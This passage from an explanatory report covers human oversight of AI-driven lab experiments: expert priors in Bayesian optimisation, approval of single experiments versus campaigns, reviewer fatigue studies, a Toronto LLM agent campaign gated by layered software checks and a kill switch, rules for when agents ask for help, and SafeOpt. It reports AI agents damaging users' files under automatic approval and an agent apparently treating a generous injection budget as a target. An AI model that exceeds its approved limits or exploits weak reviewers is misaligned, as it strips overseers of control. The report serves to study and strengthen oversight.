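Chemists usually express what they know in sentences. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) turns those sentences into a prior, using a language model only to translate them into a small fixed vocabulary, with terms for a trend in one variable, an interaction between two, or a region to penalise. Ordinary code then converts the translated document into a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9 and a belief score π(x) between 0 and 1 for every design. The trust level depends on the confidence the language model assigns to the document and on whether each belief came from the expert or the model.

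During the campaign, the software multiplies each acquisition score by

M(x) = (1 − α) + απ(x)

Suppose a chemist says that the best recipe is probably far from anything tried so far, and the code gives the three designs from the earlier table belief scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1:

| Design | Expected improvement | Belief score | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3.05 | 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
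| Middle | 3.16 | 0.3 | 2.05 | 1.17 |
| Far | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

With moderate trust the agent still runs the middle design, and with the highest trust it follows the chemist.

The multiplier doesn't fade, but it can't go below 0.1, so no belief can rule a design out. Giroux and colleagues prove that, for expected improvement with noise-free measurements and a fixed kernel, even the worst belief raises the limit on the shortfall by at most a factor of ten. A belief that gives the true best design a score of 1 doesn't raise the limit, however wrong it is about the other designs. But a factor of ten is large for a laboratory with 20 samples, and they say a misleading prior can still make a short campaign do worse than one with no prior.

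The tests were computational. On 40 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, the average shortfall was 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same optimiser without a prior. Another test replayed recordings from rats to find where to stimulate the brain to move a given leg muscle. The language model's own knowledge didn't help, but when an expert added one informative sentence, the search needed less than half as many trials to match the ordinary search's final result.

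This approach also gives the overseer a chance to catch misunderstandings before the first experiment, by reading the translated document and plotting the belief scores.

The software must treat a prohibition such as "never go above 80 °C" as a constraint and remove the forbidden designs before it compares scores. If it treated the prohibition as a belief, it might only reduce the score of a 90 °C design to a tenth, and the agent would still run that design if every other design scored even lower. A chemist who says "stay below 80 °C" might have a hunch about yield or be warning about pressure, so someone has to confirm which they meant.

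HapBO collects beliefs once, before the campaign. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) lets people add beliefs while the search is running, and uses the surrogate model to test each one and reject any that look misleading. In its experiments on tuning machine-learning models, a search given repeated deceptive advice performed about as well as one given no advice.

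People can also steer the objective in plain language. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a person comments on the results after each round, for example that the latest designs are safe enough but too heavy. A language model uses the comments to judge which result in a pair the person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round. A Gaussian process learns a score from those judgements, and a standard acquisition function picks the next batch. Across ten simulated problems, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 direct comparisons, because a remark about weight applies to every design at once. The other methods caught up as the rounds went on.

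In these tests, the person was played by a second language model that had a description of the true objective. Real people change their minds and leave things out, so the method may work less well with them. Kobalczyk and colleagues list studies with human decision-makers as future work.

### Choosing from a short list

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) let an expert pick each experiment from a few good options. The highest-scoring designs are usually almost identical, so the software starts with the top one and looks for alternatives that also score high but differ from it and from each other.

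It measures the difference with the determinant of the designs' covariance matrix. For two designs with correlation r and equal variances of 1, this is 1 − r². Suppose the top design has an expected improvement of 3.16 and there is room for one alternative:

| Alternative | Expected improvement | Correlation with the top design | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.15 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| B | 2.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
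| C | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Option A is practically the same experiment, and option C is a poor one. The software searches for the point where more variety starts to sharply reduce expected improvement, which here is B. The expert then sees each option's score and predicted outcome and chooses one, which they can do quickly and remotely.

Someone without relevant knowledge can't do much damage, since every option on the list is reasonable. In case studies that included a bioprocess and the shape of a reactor, Savage and del Rio Chanona found that the method did about as well with an uninformed person as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. But a chemist who knows that the right recipe isn't on the list can't request it during the search, although they can add their own designs to the first batch.

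### Steering without stopping the machines

Most of these methods pause experiments until the expert answers. If each experiment takes 20 minutes and the expert goes home for 12 hours, the laboratory runs 36 fewer experiments.

Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, describe how to adjust a campaign while it runs. Their advice comes from a physical laboratory at Boston University that tested more than 25,000 3D-printed structures over two years. They list six settings that an operator can change at any time: the range of each variable, the measure of performance, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the number of candidate designs that the software scores, and the data used to fit the model. Four kinds of plot help the operator decide when to change them:

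| Plot | Warning sign | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Results against each variable | The best results lie at the edge of a range | Widen the range |
| Predicted against measured results | The two barely agree | Explore more, and check the model |
| Results against distance from the latest design | The new design is much closer to earlier ones, or further away, than intended | Change the exploration weight |
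| Results on two measures of performance | Designs with the same score are good in different ways | Reconsider the objective |

The first of these checks would have flagged the RoboChem-Flex pyrrole recipe, which sat at the edge of three ranges.

The choice of data can greatly affect a model's predictions. In one of Snapp and Brown's examples, a model fitted to 13,250 results predicted about 0.7 for all the best structures and badly underestimated the latest one, because it had smoothed over a narrow peak. Refitting it to the 4,060 results nearest the peak improved the predictions there, but with only 410 results they got worse again. Snapp and Brown warn against software that automatically deletes outliers, since an exceptional material looks like one. They prefer to select data by where the design lies in the search space, not by how good the result was, and to check whether the experiment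 ran properly.

This is practical experience on an unusually large scale, but no one ran a comparison campaign without adjustments. Frequent adjustments also make a campaign harder to interpret, so the laboratory should log each one with its date and reason.

Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, tested whether experts can help if they answer only when they feel like it. One program runs the experiments without pausing. Another shows pairs of designs to the expert and updates a model of their preferences whenever an answer arrives. The first program draws a possible yield function f̃ and a possible preference function r̃ at random, as in Thompson sampling, and runs the design with the highest

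f̃(x) + γr̃(x)

In simulations with a 10% chance of receiving three expert comparisons in any round, the feedback clearly improved a Gaussian-process search on all four test functions. But the simulated expert preferred whichever design was closer to the true optimum, so the result shows only that occasional feedback can help when the expert already knows roughly where the optimum is.

Even that expert's feedback worsened the results on one of the functions when the surrogate was a neural network. Kristiadi and colleagues think the cause was the fixed weight γ = 1, and suggest reducing it as data accumulate, as CoExBO does. They also tried choosing the pairs with BALD, the score for learning a model efficiently, but it did worse than choosing them at random.

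### When a result looks wrong

People can often recognise a bad sample that the software would accept. Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues studied this in *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties* (2022), using perovskites, crystals found in solar cells. They looked for a composition that survives heat, damp and light, and measured damage by how much the film changed colour. One group of compositions was stable. Another seemed almost as stable, but many of its films were so poorly formed that the colour measurements were meaningless.

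In their method, a person grades photographs of fresh films, and a second Gaussian process predicts the grade q for compositions nobody has graded, with higher numbers for worse films. The software multiplies each acquisition score by

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(q(x)/β))

where β sets how strongly the grades count. If q/β is −2, the design keeps 88% of its score, and if it is 2, the design keeps 12%. The software asks for a grade only where the measured stability changes sharply with composition and nobody has graded a similar film.

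The researchers replayed the search 25 times, using models fitted to stability measurements and photographs from an earlier physical campaign. With human grades, the search got closer to the right composition in 15 rounds than the ordinary search did in 100, and the person saw only about 5% of the samples. Grading every sample added little. All the methods looked equally good by the usual measure of progress, the best stability found so far, so an overseer who watched only that measure would have missed the difference between them.

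Tiihonen and colleagues warn that the grades also bias the search. It collects little data on compositions that people expect to produce poor films, so its predictions for them are unreliable. Those compositions might be worth revisiting if a better way of preparing the films is found, so the researchers keep the poor samples in the record.

*Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) deals with a related problem. An instrument may produce a whole spectrum, but the optimiser needs a single number, such as the position of the highest peak. In one example, two materials get nearly the same number, 415 and 418 nanometres, although one spectrum has a lopsided peak and the other has a second peak on its shoulder.

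One remedy for poor raw data is a second Gaussian process that predicts data quality. When people know what a good spectrum looks like, software can score each new one by its similarity to a reference. When something unexpected may turn up, a person scores the latest spectra from 1 to 10 after every nine experiments. The main search then avoids designs with a predicted score of 3 or less. In a simulation with spectra distorted between settings 0.3 and 0.6, the second model placed the distortion between 0.3 and 0.59.

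Harris and colleagues also replayed data from a campaign that grew thin films with four adjustable settings. Over 200 simulated experiments, the search with human scores mapped film quality best, and random choice came second. A search that always chose the most uncertain design learned almost nothing, but it is a weak baseline because it spent most of its runs at the edges of the permitted ranges. The ground truth in this test was a model fitted to the original campaign.

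The perovskite method makes doubtful designs less likely to be chosen, whereas this one gives them a score of zero. Avoiding a region that produced a strange spectrum saves money if the measurement was faulty, but if the spectrum came from a new physical effect, the search will avoid the most interesting part of the map. A person can keep the region open by giving the spectrum a high score, but the main model will still receive a number that doesn't reflect the effect unless they also change how the software turns spectra into numbers.

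### When steering hurts

*When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which correct expert knowledge ruined a search. The task was to mix new plastic, recycled plastic, a filler and a toughening additive into a product that flowed well when melted and was stiff and tough enough. Engineers had made 25 physical batches, two of which met the stiffness and toughness limits.

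The researchers wanted to beat the engineers' results with Bayesian optimisation. They added 50 results from the company's records and described each ingredient with properties from its data sheet, which raised the number of variables from four to eleven. The first attempt failed completely because the model predicted that no recipe had any chance of meeting both limits, and none in the old records had met both. Two modified attempts each produced only one recipe that was tough enough. When the researchers dropped the extra properties and kept the four proportions, the search proposed more acceptable recipes than the engineers had made.

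The optimiser's results came from a predictive model, not from real batches. Weichert and colleagues rebuilt that model before the last attempt, so part of the improvement may come from the new model. The lesson is still plausible, because the facts from data sheets were each reasonable but together spread 50 results over too many dimensions.

Experts can also be confident and wrong. One of the four battery researchers kept trusting their own preferences after the surrogate model had improved, and CoExBO's explanations did little to make their choices more accurate. Another at first relied so heavily on the software's suggestions that asking for their opinion added little. The explanations and feedback helped reduce that reliance.

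A subtler danger is that people stay close to what they know. Savage and del Rio Chanona describe a study of semiconductor manufacturing in which experts sped up the early part of a search but seemed to slow it down later, possibly because they tended to change only one or two variables at a time. This pattern supports methods that reduce human influence over time. *BO-Muse* (2023) instead runs experiments in pairs, one chosen by the person and one by an algorithm, and proves that the search still converges on the best design whatever the person picks. However, the worse partner still chooses half the experiments, which Adachi and colleagues criticise as wasteful.

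Steering also takes time. CoExBO's 100 opening comparisons would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, which matters little if an experiment takes a day but a lot if it takes a minute. Fewer questions may be enough. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), people looked at plots of artificial functions for two minutes and then answered 25 questions from memory, and their answers made the search markedly faster. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests asking people only when the model's predictions are very uncertain or when several candidates score about the same.

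A laboratory can test whether its own experts help by sometimes running both the candidate they chose and the one they rejected. This compares the two directly, whereas CoExBO uses its surrogate model to estimate whether a choice was right. Ten such comparisons would require ten extra runs. If the expert's choice did better in eight or more of them, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a coin toss would do that well about 5% of the time.

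## What a person approves and when the agent must ask

Steering influences which experiments come next, but someone still has to decide which of them may run. A person can approve one experiment at a time, a batch, or a whole campaign.

### One experiment, a batch or a campaign

Nobody could carefully review the GPT-5 protein project's 600 mixtures a day. R&D World reports that the project took six months rather than two, which would lower the rate to 200 a day, but reviewing each mixture for three minutes would still take ten hours a day.

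Suppose a campaign runs at 200 experiments a day for ten days. With invented but plausible review times, the three levels of approval compare like this:

| What the person approves | Reviews | Total review time | Experiments that can run on one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | 2,000 of 3 minutes | 100 hours | 1 |
| Batches of 25 | 80 of 10 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 25 |
| The whole campaign | 1 of 60 minutes | 1 hour | 2,000 |

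A chemist who approves each experiment separately can use the latest result to stop a single bad mixture, but the machines have to wait for each decision. The chemist can also miss problems that arise only when experiments are combined. For example, 25 reactions that each produce 2 ml of acidic waste would overfill a 40 ml bottle, even though each reaction looks harmless on its own.

A reviewer who sees the whole batch can notice the bottle. Batches also suit laboratories that fill a plate at a time. OpenAI says GPT-5 designed its experiments in batches, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes software that checked whether each design was properly specified. Software can do this part of a review, although in that project technicians noticed the negative volume of water.

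A person who approves a whole campaign approves its objective, methods, budget and permitted samples rather than each experiment. This takes the least time, but a mistake in these limits can affect all 2,000 experiments.

### How review changes as requests pile up

Evidence from programming and medicine suggests that people judge the two-thousandth request less carefully than the first, which would make ten hours of review a day more than a staffing problem.

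Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or blocked a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers blocked. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so chemists guarding their own laboratory may do better. Anthropic reported these results while arguing for a product that replaces this kind of approval.

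Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people rejected 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans an agent presented for approval. The gap is some evidence that people think harder about a plan than about its individual steps, which favours having them approve whole campaigns rather than each experiment. However, people may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to object to.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The study had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during it, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

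Repetition may make people ignore requests more than a heavy workload does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined reminders that medical software showed to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time. These are associations, and clinicians were right to ignore some of the reminders. Still, the findings suggest that a research agent shouldn't ask for approval again when an experiment is practically identical to one a person has already approved.

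Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effects (some reports fell into both groups).

A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they can take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the laboratory's policy states. The laboratory needs to plant a fairly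 large number of proposals to get a useful estimate of the catch rate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

### An approved campaign in Toronto

Liu and colleagues tried campaign approval on a physical instrument at the University of Toronto. They had a language model agent look for the best oxidant for joining two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people then prepared the 28 wells by hand. During the campaign, the agent chose which well to inject next into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and helps identify its components by mass. The agent then interpreted the result.

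Before the campaign, the agent drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's request. They covered the objective, the measure of success, the permitted wells, the instrument method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. The researcher could approve or deny them using buttons on a card. A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act at all. The researcher could turn it off at any time without withdrawing the approval, and the change would take effect before the agent's next action. An emergency stop would block all further submissions but let an injection already in progress finish.

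The language model could not send commands to the instrument. Each request went through a chain of software checks:

1. The agent's own software checked the emergency stop, the switch, the campaign limits and the method.
2. The laboratory's record system checked that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, and opened a record for the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked its state, its queue and its own list of approved methods.
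4. After submission, the software checked whether the run had failed to start.

If a check failed, the agent received an error message explaining why, and could change its request.

During the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent execution switch was off | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
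| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent was repeating an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

In the first case, the agent posted its request in the shared project room, where the researcher could review it and turn on the switch. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

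The plate gave usable data from 26 of its 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. A separate analysis of the same measurements in the manufacturer's software gave the same top well, and three chemists agreed that the agent had identified the product correctly.

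The checks caught ordinary mistakes, such as queueing a well twice. None of the 12 requests was for a forbidden well, method or volume, so the campaign doesn't show whether those limits would stop an agent that tried to exceed them. The checks also don't cover chemical hazards.

The approval process failed once, over a change that the researcher wanted. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered in the campaign record, outside the approval step. The change did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if a typing error had made the limit 300, the software would have enforced 300. A safer system would pause the campaign and show a new card with the old and new values.

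The limit also excluded 12 other injections made outside the campaign, 11 of them before the approval. A laboratory that wants to cap its use of an instrument or a scarce sample needs a limit on total use.

### Replaying the plate with smaller budgets

Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent chose well when it had to leave some out. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored measurement for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections:

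| Budget | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. In campaigns with 8 to 24 injections, the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in total.

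With a budget of 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection. The agent had instructions to minimise injections at every budget, so the size of the budget seems to have mattered more than the instruction. Only one campaign had this budget, so the result could be chance. Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that a generous limit is harmless, because the agent may treat it as a target.

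Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replay can establish little. It used one plate and one language model, Claude Opus 5, with at most three campaigns per budget. They didn't compare the agent with Bayesian optimisation or a simple fixed schedule, and they say that random choice is not a fair baseline. Indeed, a chemist who began with the highest strength of each of the six oxidants would have measured the best well within six injections. They also didn't use the emergency stop during the physical campaign, or test a campaign that pauses for a person's decision when something specified in advance goes wrong.

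### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that works alone for eight hours needs a rule for when to interrupt someone. Suppose its next experiment has a probability p of causing harm, which would cost L. A person who is asked about the experiment would prevent the harm with probability h, and asking costs c in time and delay. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is pL. If it does, the expected loss is p(1 − h)L + c. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when

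p × L × h > c

If an action has a 0.01 probability of causing a $5,000 loss, and a person who is asked has a 0.8 chance of preventing it, asking reduces the expected loss by $40. A question costs $30, so the agent should ask. The total expected loss is $50 if the agent stays silent and $40 if it asks, including the cost of the question.

Asking breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.75%. If the true probability is 1% but the agent estimates 0.5%, it values the question at $20 and doesn't ask, which costs the laboratory an average of $10 each time. If the true probability were 10%, each failure to ask would cost an average of $370. An overseer who sees few questions may conclude that the agent has become reliable when its probabilities are badly calibrated.

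The rule also depends on how often the reviewer would prevent the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is worthwhile only if they would do so at least 60% of the time. If they caught as few problems as Anthropic's testers, the question would be worth $6.80. The laboratory would then need a better safeguard than this reviewer, such as a rule that bars the experiment, because the low value of asking wouldn't make it safe to go ahead. Unnecessary questions may make people less attentive to later ones, so c should account for that too.

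A reviewer can also block harmless experiments. If they block 5% of these, each worth $400, the cost of asking rises from $30 to about $50, and the agent should no longer ask.

Many systems use simpler triggers. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, has the agent ask when its confidence in its next action drops below a fixed threshold, when the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or when it gets stuck in a loop. A fixed threshold ignores the stakes. In the example, the break-even probability of harm would be 7.5% for a loss of $500 and 0.075% for a loss of $50,000. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help also isn't guaranteed to be optimal for agents that offer it.

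The list of irreversible actions is cruder than the formula, but under the list an agent that underestimates a probability still has to ask. A laboratory could use a list for its few most damaging actions and the formula for everything else.

### Do agents ask at the right time?

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested a similar rule on simulated robots that had failed at a task. A robot could act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The right repair cost 1 unit, the wrong one cost 11, and a question cost 3. The simulated person gave the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If a robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Acting has the lower expected cost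 when the chance of being right is above about 59%.

They gave this choice to six small open models that can interpret images, and varied the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. None responded sensibly to the penalty. Three asked on essentially every attempt even when it was high, while another asked only 19–29% of the time even when it was low. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, since one reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object and another reported 100. Larger models may do better, but Pathak and Krishna's advice to base the decision to ask on an agent's measured accuracy and the stated penalties, rather than on the confidence it reports, is sensible for any agent. In a laboratory, that means estimating p from the outcomes of similar past experiments.

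Sometimes the agent should check an instrument, such as a balance, before it interrupts a chemist, because a reading takes less effort to get. When a robot dropped an object, a program that read the robot's force sensors could identify the cause 99% of the time, while no program that used camera images did better than 55%.

When several agents share one overseer, they can't each decide independently when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search records for missing information, ask a person, or work on another part of the task. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so it can't be found by scoring each agent separately. The paper proposes a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair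 would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, the policy reduced costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it leaves out the effect of fatigue.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The formula needs a probability for each harm, which an agent can't supply for a harm nobody has thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that is cautious about these harms too. It considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a weight, which it updates with Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it selects models from the largest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the selected models.

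Suppose the agent can run a familiar recipe or a hotter version, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| Model | Weight | Familiar recipe | Hotter recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat helps a lot | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Heat helps a little | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Heat bursts the tube | 7% | 0.5 | 0 |

The remaining 3% is spread over other models. An agent that maximised its average reward would choose the hotter recipe. With β = 85%, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also chooses the hotter recipe. With β = 95%, it must also consider the third model, which lowers the hotter recipe's worst case to 0. The familiar recipe's worst case is 0.5, so the agent runs the familiar recipe.

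An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as an experienced chemist, choose the action. It decides when to defer by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward plus a random positive amount. If the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its worst-case reward is zero, meaning that every option could end in disaster. The mentor chooses the action, so they can't simply rubber-stamp the agent's suggestion.

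Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the starting weight of a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore almost certainly keeps considering this model and avoids the event, even though no one has described the event to it.

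The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is 0.001, β = 95% gives a limit of 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 1% requires β = 99.999%. An agent that pessimistic would probably defer constantly at first. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses the actions would help, because the true model would gain weight.

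The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, so they don't cover misspecification. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. The results about performance and deferring hold only in the long run. The full calculation is impractical except with very simple sets of models.

The theorem also poses a problem for research agents because it covers every unprecedented event that the agent's models can represent, including good ones, so it applies to the first synthesis of a useful material as well as to the first explosion. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor and would mostly work in areas that people had already explored. Once an accident has happened, the theorem no longer limits the chance of another, although the agent may have learned from the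 first.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) drops the Bayesian model. It proves that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor can shrink to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), notes that an agent can also aim to limit total irreversible damage. This goal suits a laboratory that is more likely to ruin many samples than to have one explosion.

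The positive result depends on local generalisation, which is Plaut and colleagues' term for the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption can fail in chemistry. If a mixture is stable at 79 °C but decomposes violently at 81 °C, the mentor's approval of the first temperature is poor evidence that the second is safe.

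## Learning a safety boundary while experimenting

Suppose a mixture is safe at 80 °C and decomposes violently at some higher temperature that nobody knows. The best yield may lie just below that temperature, so an agent that never goes above 80 °C could miss it. To find the boundary by experiment, the agent has to run reactions near it, and a reaction that crosses it could destroy the reactor.

The agent can approach the boundary safely if each run shows how much room is left. Suppose the laboratory measures a safety margin, such as unused cooling capacity, and a margin below zero is dangerous. At 80 °C the reading is 10, with an error of at most 1, so the true margin is at least 9. If the margin can fall by at most 3 per degree in either direction, it is still at least 0 from 77 °C to 83 °C. The agent can test any temperature in this range but none outside it. The range is its safe set,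 the designs it currently has grounds to treat as safe.

If the agent then runs the reaction at 83 °C and measures a margin of 7, the true margin there is at least 6, and the safe set grows to 85 °C. A reading of 1 wouldn't extend the set. An instrument that could only detect whether the mixture had exploded would be useless here, because it would give no warning before the explosion.

### SafeOpt, step by step

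*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. A person supplies a few designs known to be safe, a threshold h, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the safety measure f can change per unit of distance between designs (3 per degree in the example).

SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the readings and uses its mean μ and standard deviation s to calculate a lower and an upper bound for each design:

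ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βs(x), u(x) = μ(x) + βs(x)

The multiplier β sets how cautious the bounds are. The software never lets a design's range widen again once results have narrowed it. A new design x′ joins the safe set if some design x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two. With a lower bound of 9 at 80 °C and a threshold of 0, this gives the limit of 83 °C again.

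SafeOpt doesn't run every safe design. It considers only those that could be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set, and those that could enlarge the set if the reading came out at their upper bound. Among these, it runs the design with the widest range. The original version maximises the same quantity that it keeps above the threshold, so suppose the laboratory wants the temperature with the largest margin and can set only whole degrees:

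| Temperature | Range for the margin | Could be the best? | Could enlarge the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 °C | 1 to 7 | No | Yes |
| 78 °C | 4 to 5 | No | No |
| 80 °C | 9 to 11 | Yes | No |
| 82 °C | 4 to 14 | Yes | Yes |
| 83 °C | 1 to 15 | Yes | Yes |

The agent tests 83 °C, at the edge of its safe set. It will often choose designs at the edge, because they tend to have wide ranges and are the most likely to add new designs to the safe set. If the software has put the edge slightly too far out, the agent will probably discover the mistake by crossing the real boundary.

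Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that runs the safe design with the highest upper confidence bound. That rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor designs near the boundary that would have led to better ones beyond them.

Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several separate constraints when tuning robots. This version would let a laboratory maximise yield while keeping both a temperature margin and a pressure margin above zero. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes choosing the most informative design among those judged safe, which brings the information objective into the same framework.

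### What SafeOpt guarantees

The user picks a failure probability δ and an accuracy ε. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every design the agent runs satisfies f(x) ≥ h and the agent can, after a finite number of runs, name a design within ε of the best one it could safely reach. This probability covers the whole campaign, so with δ = 0.01, no more than about one campaign in a hundred should include any unsafe runs.

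SafeOpt's guarantee covers only recipes it can safely reach. If 90 to 100 °C is dangerous and the best recipe is at 110 °C, SafeOpt will never find it, because no chain of safe steps leads there. SafeOpt can also require many runs. Halving ε multiplies the proof's upper limit on the number of runs required by at least four.

The proof holds only if the starting designs are safe, the Lipschitz constant is correct and the measurement noise stays within a known limit. It also requires an upper limit on the norm of f, which turned out to be the hardest condition to meet.

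SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe design in simulations or in replays of recorded data on movie ratings and on electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries, whereas an ordinary upper confidence bound search soon did. For the rats, the researchers had fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations, but a laboratory starting on new chemistry would have no such data.

### Why the guarantee often fails in practice

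The original proof sets the multiplier at

β = √(2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ))

where B is a limit on the square of the norm, t is the number of the run, and γ is the most information that t runs could give about f. For the twentieth run with δ = 0.01, even a γ of 1 makes β about 363. Few designs would have a lower bound above the threshold if the agent had to subtract 363 standard deviations.

Programmers therefore used a smaller value. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, typically a constant 2, 3 or 4. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean contains about 95% of a normal distribution, but that probability applies to one design at a time. The safety proof requires the true curve to stay within its range at every design throughout the campaign. In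 a simulation with 100 artificial functions, the curve left the range for at least one design in an average of 2,727 of every 10,000 data sets, with huge variation between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions whose true norm was 10:

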